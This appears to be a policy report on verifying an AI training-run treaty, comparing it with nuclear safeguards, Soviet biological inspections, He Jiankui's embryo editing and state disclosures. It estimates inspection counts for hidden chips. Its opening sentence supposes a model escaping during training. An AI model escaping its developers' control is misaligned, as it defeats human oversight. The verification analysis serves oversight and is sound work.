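Accidents would then be rare, and inspectors could not count on one happening in time. An early version of a model might escape during training and alert outsiders before the run finished. But if an accident happened only after the run, the model would already exist, however quickly inspectors detected the accident.

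## Declarations and inspections

Inspectors who arrived in North Korea in 1992 found within a few months that its plutonium contradicted its declaration, after North Korea let them into the plant that held the evidence. In Iraq, inspectors visited a nuclear research center throughout the 1980s without noticing that scientists were trying to enrich uranium in nearby buildings, which Iraq had not let them enter.

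Inspectors would have to check what declared data centers do and search for undeclared chips. Several tools for checking data centers are unfinished. Searching for hidden chips requires less new technology but may require many visits. Finding a training run just large enough to violate MIRI's draft could take about 91,000 visits a year in the United States, three times the number of federal workplace safety inspections.

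### How inspectors catch a false declaration

IAEA safeguards begin with bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear sites and the material at each, and operators record everything that arrives or leaves. For any period:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

A plant that starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg should hold 550 kg. If inspectors measure 530 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 20 kg. Small gaps are normal because no measurement is exact.

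A cheating state can submit false accounts, but Baker points out that detailed lies are easier to disprove than vague ones. The figures for each site have to agree with one another and with what inspectors find there.

Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. A thief could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers and precise measurements of a random sample. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think as little as an eighth of that could be enough.

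Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A broken seal means someone may have opened a container, and a camera records who approached it. If neither shows a disturbance, inspectors can rely on their previous measurement. They also compare buildings with the declared floor plans to look for hidden rooms and altered equipment.

Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. They also visit at random times so that operators cannot plan around the schedule.

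### How many sites to visit

Inspectors who cannot check every site can choose some at random. Suppose that d of N sites are violating the rules and inspectors visit n. Each violating site has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping a visit, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. If inspectors will accept a chance β of missing every violator, they need:

n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

With 1,000 sites, 10 violators and 95 percent confidence, β is 0.05:

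n ≈ 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 259

The number rises steeply when there are fewer violators to find.

| Violating sites among 1,000 | Visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30 |
| 50 | 59 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 5 | 451 |
| 2 | 777 |
| 1 | 950 |

The number of random visits inspectors need depends more on the share of sites in violation than on the total number of sites. If 1 percent are in violation, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one takes 259 visits among 1,000 sites and only about 300 among 100,000. Random visits therefore work well when violations are common but badly when there is a single violator. A tip that narrows 1,000 possible sites to 20 reduces the visits needed to find a single violator from 950 to 19.

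The formula assumes that a visit to a violating site always exposes the violation. If inspectors recognize only half of the violations at the sites they visit, the number of visits needed rises from 259 to about 518.

The right level of confidence depends on what a violator stands to gain. Parshall uses a rule from the theory of inspections, under which a rational actor cheats only if:

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

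If the gain from cheating is nine times the penalty, inspectors need a detection chance of at least 90 percent to deter it.

Governments may choose the number of inspections for political reasons. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

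### What ordinary safeguards missed

Iraq's declared sites included research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors checked the reactor fuel about twice a year and found it in order. Elsewhere in the complex, scientists were working on uranium enrichment with large electromagnets. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so before 1991.

After the Gulf War, inspectors had much wider powers. In June 1991 they photographed trucks hauling enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. Iraq admitted the enrichment work the following month.

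Ordinary safeguards, which were meant to verify the material that states declared, also missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. According to expert explanations that Baker collected, the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plants and thought most states would find it too difficult to produce bomb material without outside help. The experts cite little evidence for these explanations.

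Safeguards have a much better record at declared sites. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under these safeguards. Iraq came closest in 1990, when it began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel, but the Gulf War ended the project.

### The plutonium samples from North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the plant.

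Laboratories could date the samples by their radioactive decay. One form of plutonium, Pu-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and turns into americium. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, which then builds up again:

americium / remaining Pu-241 = 2^(years since separation / 14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three. If North Korea had told the truth, every sample would have pointed to 1990, but the samples pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also contained a different mix of plutonium isotopes from the declared plutonium.

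The samples showed that the declaration was false but not how much plutonium it omitted. To find out, the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it later suspended that decision.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

The failure in Iraq persuaded governments to give inspectors more access. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must also declare its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories, its nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings at its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice.

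Inspectors can also ask to visit almost any other place in the country. At an undeclared location, they must start with environmental samples and can look further only if the results leave a question unresolved. A state that cannot provide access may offer an alternative, such as sampling at a neighboring site.

Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the protocol applied to it. The protocol may have deterred some states, but it is voluntary, so a government that wants a secret plant can decline to sign. Iraq, Libya and Syria had no protocol in force during their secret work, and Iran did much of its secret work before it began applying one in 2003.

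The protocol did help inspectors find old violations. They used it to gain access to the undeclared Iranian sites where they found uranium particles, and it helped expose small past experiments in South Korea.

There have been so few serious attempts that a clean record is weak evidence of how well the protocol works. If a system has faced one attempt and caught it, its true detection rate could be as low as 5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Catching ten out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74 percent. The IAEA is often slow to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. For 2021, it was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states with a protocol.

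### What inspectors can see in Iran

Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, and it has not let inspectors return to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Further attacks hit Iranian nuclear facilities in the war that began on February 28, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

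Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on June 12, 2025, but the agency has never seen it. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report from November 13, which says the agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

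The inspectors' long absence also makes Iran's uranium harder to account for. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below weapons grade. If inspectors return, they can measure whatever Iran shows them, but they will find it much harder to establish whether the rest is under rubble or in a hidden store.

At an IAEA meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information.

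### The visits to Soviet and Russian biological sites

The Biological Weapons Convention gave Britain and the United States no right to inspect the Soviet program that Vladimir Pasechnik had described, so they had to negotiate each visit. David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, describes the process in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002). The talks over which sites the visitors would see and for how long gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

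The visitors toured four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. At the Vector virus institute, technical staff said they were researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, officials said enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. It saw derelict bunkers and weapons-filling lines from a program the United States had ended in 1969, and the Soviet side claimed the Americans were keeping the program in reserve.

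In September 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit any non-military biological site. In the joint statement, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Russia said it had dissolved the defense ministry department responsible for the offensive program. The experts visited five sites over the next 16 months, according to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament. They found large production facilities in reinforced buildings, chambers for testing clouds of germs, and space for weapons-filling lines.

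The visitors and Russia also disagreed over what counted as one site. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other organizations that the visitors suspected. Russia treated these organizations as separate sites and would open them only if the visitors gave up other sites on their list.

During the return visits to the United States, Russian inspectors asked to see two Pfizer sites in 1994. The company was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene personally. Kelly writes that the episode sent "shock waves" through the American pharmaceutical industry.

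The process stalled because Russia refused to open its military biological sites. The visits had strengthened Pasechnik's evidence but could not establish that the program had ended.

### Checking a declared data center

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent ways to check work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. If one failed, the others could still expose a violation.

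| Layer | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A protected record of what each chip ran | Simple versions are common; none is yet reliable against a determined state |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the amount of computing fits the declared work | Needs more research and tamper-proof equipment |
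| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Already in use for other treaties |

The first three layers would allow bookkeeping like the IAEA's. At the speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If the operator's declared jobs account for only 1.5 × 10²⁴, the chips could have done another 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is more than MIRI's draft allows in a single training run. Power readings could show whether the chips were idle for the rest of the time.

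Inspectors would also need to check that the operator had described the declared jobs truthfully. They could do this by repeating part of the work. The operator would hand over the code, the data and copies of the model saved at different points in training. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen intervals on a computer that both sides trust, and compare each result with the next saved copy. If the operator had falsified 100 of 1,000 intervals, then by the sampling formula, rerunning 30 would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

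This method is not ready for use against a state. An operator might design code and data to pass the test, and researchers still need ways to detect that. The two sides would also have to build the trusted computers.

Some older tools would need less adaptation. Inspectors could compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with a registry, seal the server racks and install cameras. The equipment exists, but no agreement gives international inspectors the right to use it in data centers. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centers would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

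Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Fewer inspections would be necessary as secure monitoring features became available. The draft also allows challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected undeclared sites. Challenge inspections have only been proposed for AI, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt such an agreement today.

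Secrecy could limit inspectors' access to data centers, as it limited their access in Russia. The same chips may serve a company's customers, its research and a military program. Daley warns that records of their use could reveal how a leading laboratory works and how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. If governments restrict what inspectors see for this reason, the other side will be less sure that they are complying and may demand more access. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that can confirm compliance while disclosing as little else as possible. Researchers have tested methods for this on a few narrow tasks, but not in a system that has to withstand a hostile government.

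### How many visits a search for hidden chips would take

Parshall applies the sampling formula to small groups of chips hidden behind the electricity meters of larger businesses. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide a group of 16 H100s. A two-year training run of 10²⁶ operations would require 131 such groups. Inspectors would need to make about 5,300 random visits, or 2,650 a year, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

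The table gives the annual number for different runs. The last column assumes that inspectors do not know the size of the hidden groups and must therefore search for several sizes at once.

| Size of run | Groups of 16 chips | Visits a year if every visit succeeds | Visits a year if half succeed | Visits a year if group size is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 48,000 | 40,000 |
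| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 5,300 | 6,700 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency, does about 30,000 inspections a year, according to Parshall. Most of the estimates are well below that. The largest training runs are the easiest to find because they need the most sites.

The smallest prohibited runs are much harder to detect. Under the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft, would need only two groups of 16 chips. Inspectors would have to make about 91,000 visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of them.

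Larger groups of chips would not necessarily help the violator. A group of 2,048 draws 3.3 MW, and Parshall estimates that fewer than 1,000 American sites use enough power to conceal it. About 330 visits a year would probably find it, if every visit succeeds.

These numbers also depend on how well electricity records narrow the search. The simplest screening method Parshall tested, which looks for a lasting rise in monthly use, missed 17 to 26 percent of the chips hidden behind smaller businesses. To find those chips, inspectors would have to include smaller businesses in the random visits, roughly doubling the total. If half of all visits also failed, the total for a run spread over many sites would be about four times as high.

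Even a government searching its own territory would need the legal power to enter private buildings. Foreign inspectors would need the host's permission for thousands of visits a year. In Russia, the British and American teams made only five visits in 16 months.

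## Disclosure by the people doing the work

He Jiankui planned to announce the first gene-edited babies himself, with a journal article and an exclusive news story. In November 2018, a reporter exposed the experiment first, after finding it in a public registry. He Jiankui had entered it there about two weeks earlier. By then the project had been under way for at least 21 months, and about 60 people outside it knew or suspected what he was doing.

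Governments have also revealed secret programs when they expected to gain from it, as South Africa did in 1993 and North Korea in 2010. An AI developer might announce a secret model to win customers or recruit staff. But it could benefit from the model for a long time without telling anyone.

### How the embryo experiment began

He Jiankui told the Associated Press in October 2018 that he had been working on the experiment for more than two years, according to Newser's *Scientist Behind Gene-Edited Babies Kept Work Shrouded in Secrecy*. The most detailed account of those years, *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), dates his application for ethics approval to March 7, 2017. That month he began recruiting couples through an AIDS advocacy group in Beijing.

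All the husbands had HIV and none of the wives did. Doctors could already stop the fathers from infecting their children by washing the sperm, so the editing was supposed to protect the children from infection later in life. It targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein HIV uses to enter cells.

On June 10, 2017, two couples came to He Jiankui's university and went through the consent forms with him. AP reporter Marchione found that the forms called the project an "AIDS vaccine development" program. He Jiankui said he had personally told participants that nobody had tried embryo editing before and that it carried risks. The couples also had a financial reason to agree. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* puts the value of their fertility treatment, care and allowances at $40,000.

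Eight couples enrolled in He Jiankui's experiment. He said he edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 in six transfer attempts before one woman became pregnant with twins. According to an article from Stanford Law School, the successful transfer took place in late March or early April 2018 and the twins were born in October. Marchione dates the birth to November.

Some hospital staff did not know what the project involved. He Jiankui and Michael Deem, his former doctoral adviser at Rice University in Texas, said they had withheld the information to protect the fathers' privacy. The South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three years in modified baby case* reports that a Chinese court later found that He Jiankui had fabricated information and that doctors had unknowingly implanted edited embryos. Medical privacy gave staff an innocent explanation for the secrecy,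 as the cover stories did at Biopreparat.

### The disputed ethics approval

The application to Shenzhen HarMoniCare Women and Children's Hospital had the signatures of seven ethics committee members. The committee's head, Lin Zhitong, was a hospital administrator and had been a director of Direct Genomics, He Jiankui's DNA sequencing company. Lin defended the project to the AP, saying, "We think this is ethical."

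After the story broke, the hospital said its committee had never met to discuss the study and that it suspected someone had forged the signatures. The court agreed that He Jiankui had used forged ethics documents, according to China Daily. But it heard the case in private, and the public findings do not explain why the committee's head had defended the study. The hospital also had an obvious reason to distance itself from the study. Whether or not the approval was genuine, it let He Jiankui tell other scientists that he had permission.

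### Why the people he told kept quiet

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. Cohen describes how several of them reacted:

- **Stephen Quake**, his former adviser at Stanford University, said he had discouraged the project. When he heard about the pregnancy in April 2018, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
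- **Craig Mello**, a Nobel laureate who advised Direct Genomics, objected that the experiment put the child's health at risk and asked not to be kept informed.
- **Matthew Porteus**, a Stanford pediatrician, spent at least half an hour telling him why it was wrong and assumed he had dissuaded him. He Jiankui had already tried to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.
- **Steve Lombardi**, a business consultant, urged him to consider the ethics but also looked for investors in a related company.

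At least one official may have known too. He Jiankui wrote in a text message that he had discussed the timing of his announcement with "Mayor Xie". Two associates identified this person as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. The deputy mayor did not respond to Cohen's questions.

The scientists had no clear duty to report him. Francis Collins, then director of the US National Institutes of Health, told the AP that they had an ethical responsibility but not a legal one. The rules were also unclear, so a scientist could think the project reckless without being sure it was illegal. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies had concluded that trials of embryo editing "might be permitted" under strict conditions, and China's 2003 rules for fertility clinics may not have had the force of law.

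There was also no obvious authority to tell, because no international body enforces the rules of bioethics (Associated Press, *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?*, 2018). Porteus urged He Jiankui to talk to senior Chinese colleagues, which left the reporting to He, who had the most to lose from it. Porteus later said he "could have raised a hue and cry".

Scientists also routinely discuss unpublished work in confidence, and someone who breaks that confidence may not be told about the next project. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, spent many hours with He Jiankui and hoped their relationship would restrain him. Whistleblower laws would probably have made little difference, because they mainly protect employees and most of these people did not work for him.

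Suppose the 60 were as likely to talk as the people who knew about doping on Lance Armstrong's team, who leaked once per 180 person-years. Even if all 60 had known for 21 months, there would have been a 56 percent chance that none of them exposed the project. Many had known for less time, which makes their silence even more likely.

### What the reporter found

On November 8, 2018, He Jiankui registered the study in China's public registry of clinical trials without telling Ferrell. Leading medical journals generally require registration, so he may have created the record that exposed him because he wanted to publish.

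Antonio Regalado, a reporter at MIT Technology Review, found the documents and published his story, *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies*, on November 25, 2018. The documents described a plan to edit embryos and transfer them to women, and included genetic tests on fetuses as late as 24 weeks into pregnancy. Regalado could not establish whether any baby had been born.

The AP already had that information. Its reporters had been talking to He Jiankui and his colleagues for at least seven weeks, and they published his claim of a twin birth soon after Regalado's story appeared. They could not independently confirm the claim. He Jiankui also released five unfinished videos defending the experiment.

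He had once planned to announce the birth around November 20, but Ferrell and the laboratory staff were alarmed and asked Quake to persuade him to publish a paper first. He later planned to go public a month or two after an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, which began on November 27. Regalado's report therefore probably brought the disclosure forward by only one to three months.

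At the summit, He Jiankui presented his data and revealed that a second woman was pregnant. His talk drew strong criticism, and the Chinese government ordered his team to stop work. The order probably prevented more pregnancies. He had discussed opening a clinic in China with John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, and the two had met officials on the island of Hainan that October.

How long the work stayed hidden depends on when it began.

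| Starting point | Date | Time until Regalado's report |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project, by his own account | By October 2016 | More than 2 years |
| Application for ethics approval | March 7, 2017 | 21 months |
| First consent meeting | June 10, 2017 | 17 months |
| First known transfer of an edited embryo | By January 2018 | About 10 months or more |
| Birth of the twins | October 2018 | Less than 2 months |

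The best estimate is that the whole project lasted 21 months, counting from the ethics application, which is the first firmly dated step. The prohibited part was shorter, because laboratory research on embryos was legal.

Some outsiders had specific, correct information much earlier. Quake and Mello learned of the pregnancy in April 2018, 13 months after the ethics application. By a strict definition, that was detection, but it had no effect because neither alerted anyone who could intervene.

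### The trial and the new rules

In December 2019 the court fined He Jiankui 3 million yuan, about $430,000, in addition to his prison sentence, according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). Two embryologists who had worked with him received lighter sentences. The court said that three edited babies had been born, which confirmed a birth from the second pregnancy.

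The three men were charged only with practicing medicine illegally, and none of them was a qualified doctor. Townsend (2020), in *Human genome editing*, suggests that the law might not have covered what they did if they had held medical licenses.

China has since closed that gap. Its Civil Code and Criminal Law now prohibit implanting edited embryos, according to Zou, Li and Tao's *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025). In 2024 the science ministry issued an ethics guideline that bars all clinical research on heritable editing, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Irresponsible’: China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing* (2024).

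A broader State Council rule on new biomedical technologies, the *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research* (2025), took effect on May 1, 2026. It prohibits research that uses banned technologies or raises major ethical concerns, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game*. These changes make it much clearer that an experiment like He Jiankui's is illegal. People who want to report one may still find it hard to know whom to tell, because several agencies have overlapping responsibilities, according to Zou and colleagues.

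Companies that want to edit embryos now present their plans openly. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be safe. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, said it wanted to prevent serious genetic diseases and would begin with animal research. Both had a reason to be public because they needed investors and scientific staff. But a company that announces its plans may not disclose every step. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked for places that allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. American law prevents regulators from considering trials that would use edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

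### South Africa's admission

South Africa's nuclear strategy allowed for disclosure. Stumpf, who led the committee that dismantled the weapons, describes three phases that the government approved in 1978 (Stumpf 1995). At first, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If the country was threatened with attack, the government would privately tell the United States or another power, hoping for help. If that failed, it would consider a public announcement or a nuclear test. It never went beyond the first phase.

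President F.W. de Klerk ended South Africa's nuclear weapons program in February 1990 but kept the dismantling secret. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without mentioning its former weapons. The treaty required it to declare its nuclear material, but not a weapons program it had already ended.

That material aroused suspicion. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, inspectors found about 400 kg of highly enriched uranium. The African National Congress, the main opposition movement, pressed the government to reveal its past work. On March 24, 1993, de Klerk complained in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session of Parliament* that press allegations were starting to resemble a campaign and were harming the country's civilian nuclear business.

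The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), written the day after de Klerk's disclosure, judged that press reports and scrutiny had "probably forced de Klerk's hand". The disclosure was therefore only partly voluntary. By de Klerk's account, it came 19 years after the decision to build a deterrent. Stumpf says the program was officially for peaceful explosives until about 1977, which would make the delay about 16 years.

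Carlin (1993), in *De Klerk's bomb story 'incomplete'*, reported that de Klerk had promised full information but that officials confirmed they had shredded the relevant documents. Inspectors could still check the uranium, and in September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what South Africa's pilot enrichment plant could have produced.

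### North Korea's centrifuge hall

North Korean officials denied having an enrichment program during all six earlier visits by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. He returned in November 2010, more than a year after North Korea had publicly announced success with experimental enrichment. He expected to see a couple of dozen centrifuges, but his hosts showed him a hall with about 2,000.

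The hall was at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, in a building that Hecker had entered in 2008, when it was a fuel plant. In *A Return Trip to North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010), Hecker reports that the North Koreans said construction had started in April 2009, the month they expelled inspectors. The new plant had gone undetected for 19 months at one of the country's best-known nuclear sites.

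The disclosure seems to have been partly improvised. *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (Crail, 2010) reports that staff at Yongbyon told another American visitor, Jack Pritchard, about the plant, which surprised Foreign Ministry officials. Pritchard warned the officials that outsiders would doubt North Korea's claim that the plant was for electricity and urged them to show it to inspectors or to Hecker. A plant engineer told Hecker that the staff had not wanted to show it to him but that their superiors had ordered them to.

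North Korea controlled what Hecker saw. His guides hurried him through the plant, and he could not confirm that the centrifuges were running. He concluded from the speed of construction that the centrifuges must have been installed somewhere else first. The visit revealed one plant and suggested that North Korea had another it had not disclosed. *North Korea from 30000 feet*, a later analysis of satellite images, reports that North Korea refused requests for a return visit.

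### Whether an AI developer would reveal a secret model

He Jiankui wanted scientific recognition, which he could not get in secret. He also seems to have expected approval. When a bioethicist at the summit asked whether he understood the ethical guidelines, he said he felt he had "complied with all the criteria". An AI researcher who broke an explicit ban would find it harder to believe they had complied, and publishing a paper about the model would mean admitting the violation.

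A company would have stronger commercial reasons to reveal a secret model. It needs customers, and a reputation for having leading models helps it attract researchers and investors. But it could keep the model secret and still sell a weaker one trained on the secret model's answers, or use the secret model to improve its other products.

A government would have less need for publicity. Even if it wanted a deterrent, it might follow South Africa's plan and reveal the model only in a crisis. Fear of sanctions or an attack would also give it reason to stay silent.

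A government might still confess as part of a settlement. South Africa had already dismantled its bombs, so it gave up little by admitting they had existed. Inspectors could also measure the remaining uranium. An AI developer could offer to delete its model, but inspectors would struggle to confirm that nobody had kept a copy. Other countries would therefore value the confession less and might offer less in return.

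Even a developer who wanted credit would probably wait until the model was finished. He Jiankui waited until after the gene-edited twins were born. An AI developer who announced a prohibited training run in progress would risk losing both the model and the chips. Inspectors who relied on voluntary disclosure would usually learn of a violation too late to prevent it.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

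AI companies already use models that the public does not know about. This is evidence about how well they keep secrets, but because it is lawful, it is not evidence about how often they would cheat.

The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) estimates that in early 2026 the best undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The institute, an American think tank that supports the Trump administration, wants companies to give the government access to such models. Some of this gap is routine, because companies need time to add safeguards and reduce running costs before a release.

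Companies sometimes announce a model well before they release it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later, which suggests that the company saw more advantage in publicity than in secrecy. News also leaks. The institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor to its Mythos 5 model in late June 2026, which appeared within weeks of that date. But it is much easier to learn that a model exists than to learn what it can do or how much computation its training used.

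Companies can also benefit from a model without releasing it, by using it to speed up their own research. Anthropic says its staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had on average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80 percent of it. As this benefit grows, a developer depends less on customers to make a secret model worthwhile.

Current American policy mostly relies on companies to come forward. An executive order of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary process that gives the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before their developers release them to other trusted partners. A company that plans no release would not trigger this process. The order also provides for talks about models still in development, but the institute says it is unclear whether those talks would include access or testing. It notes that Safe Superintelligence,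 founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, and says the government cannot see its work.

The institute proposes that companies report a model as soon as it matches or exceeds their previous best, whether or not they intend to release it. Companies could then no longer choose when to disclose, but the rule would still depend on them to test their models and report the results honestly. It would also take effect only after a model had acquired the new abilities.

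## From suspicion to proof and action

By 1969 the American government had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and President Richard Nixon agreed to help keep it secret. Hidden programs have often continued despite good evidence of them, because stopping one requires someone to suspect it, confirm it, tell others who can help, and then respond, and attempts have failed at each step.

| Step | What went wrong |
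|---|---|
| Suspicion | American analysts recognized Israel's Dimona plant only in late 1960, at least two years after construction began |
| Confirmation | The CIA watched Syria's reactor site but did not identify the reactor until Israel shared photographs in 2007 |
| Disclosure to others | After 1969 the United States kept what it knew about Israel's weapons from other governments |
| Response | American officials understood Pakistan's nuclear progress in the 1980s but kept sending aid |

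Historians Avner Cohen and William Burr, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, argue that the Dimona project might not have survived if the United States had found it a year or two earlier and pressured its suppliers, France and Norway.

In Pakistan's case, the United States had good information but needed Pakistan's help to arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet army. From 1985, American law allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents kept certifying this until 1990, when Soviet troops had already left Afghanistan.

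*Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) draws on eight case histories and discussions with more than 50 officials and experts. It concludes that a failure to act was "rarely due to a lack of timely intelligence". Policymakers usually had other priorities or believed they had no good options. The White House succeeded when it acted on early signs in South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on the United States for their defense.

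### How often intelligence estimates were wrong

The political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War with what researchers now believe about each nuclear program. In an article for the website Good Authority, he reports that well over 90 percent of American and British estimates were correct. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates of a program's progress were ten times as common as overestimates.

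Estimates were less accurate for large programs and, surprisingly, for programs that relied heavily on imports. They were more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter, even when inspectors saw only declared sites.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, tested something narrower: whether American analysts correctly judged which countries wanted the bomb. The study covers about 200 judgments from 1957 to 1966, most of them about the next ten years. According to its online appendix, Miller scored them as follows:

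| Analysts' judgment | Country sought the bomb | Country did not |
|---|---|---|
| Better than even odds that it would | Correct | False positive |
| Less than even odds | False negative | Correct |

Miller left out 54 other judgments because words such as "might" made them impossible to score.

Analysts were right 49 percent of the time in 1957–58 and 87 percent of the time in 1960–66. In the first period, always answering "no" would have been right 58 percent of the time. Most of the early errors were false positives about friendly countries such as Canada and Italy. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from those mistakes.

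*Misunderestimation* (2006), an earlier study of 16 countries, reached a very different conclusion. It found that the United States had overestimated the countries' programs much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. In *Weapons grade*, Koch reports that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery counted nine overestimates among the 16.

Montgomery and Bollfrass may disagree partly because they counted different things. Montgomery gave each country one verdict, while Bollfrass counted individual estimates, so a country with one notorious error could also have many correct estimates. Montgomery's list also included North Korea, partly because he doubted that it had a developed enrichment program, but North Korea revealed its centrifuge hall later in 2010.

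The CIA essay *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* points out that many judgments cannot be checked because the facts are not available, which is a more basic weakness of all these scores. If analysts said a country had no program and nobody ever found the one it had, researchers would score the estimate as correct. The true share of underestimates could therefore be even higher.

Past mistakes also affect how much proof analysts demand. Bakich (2019), in *Article Review 119*, describes research by Cullen Nutt on Libya and Syria. After missing Libya's nuclear program entirely, Israeli intelligence was quick to suspect Syria. The CIA, which had wrongly accused Iraq, was slow to draw the same conclusion from similar information. Bakich finds the argument plausible but incomplete. The argument predicts that American analysts would be quick to see links between Iraq and al-Qaeda after failing to prevent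 the September 11 attacks, but they remained skeptical.

### Iraq and yellow rain

Iraq is the main exception to the pattern of underestimates. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The nuclear judgment relied heavily on aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, but centrifuge experts at the US Energy Department thought they were more likely for rockets.

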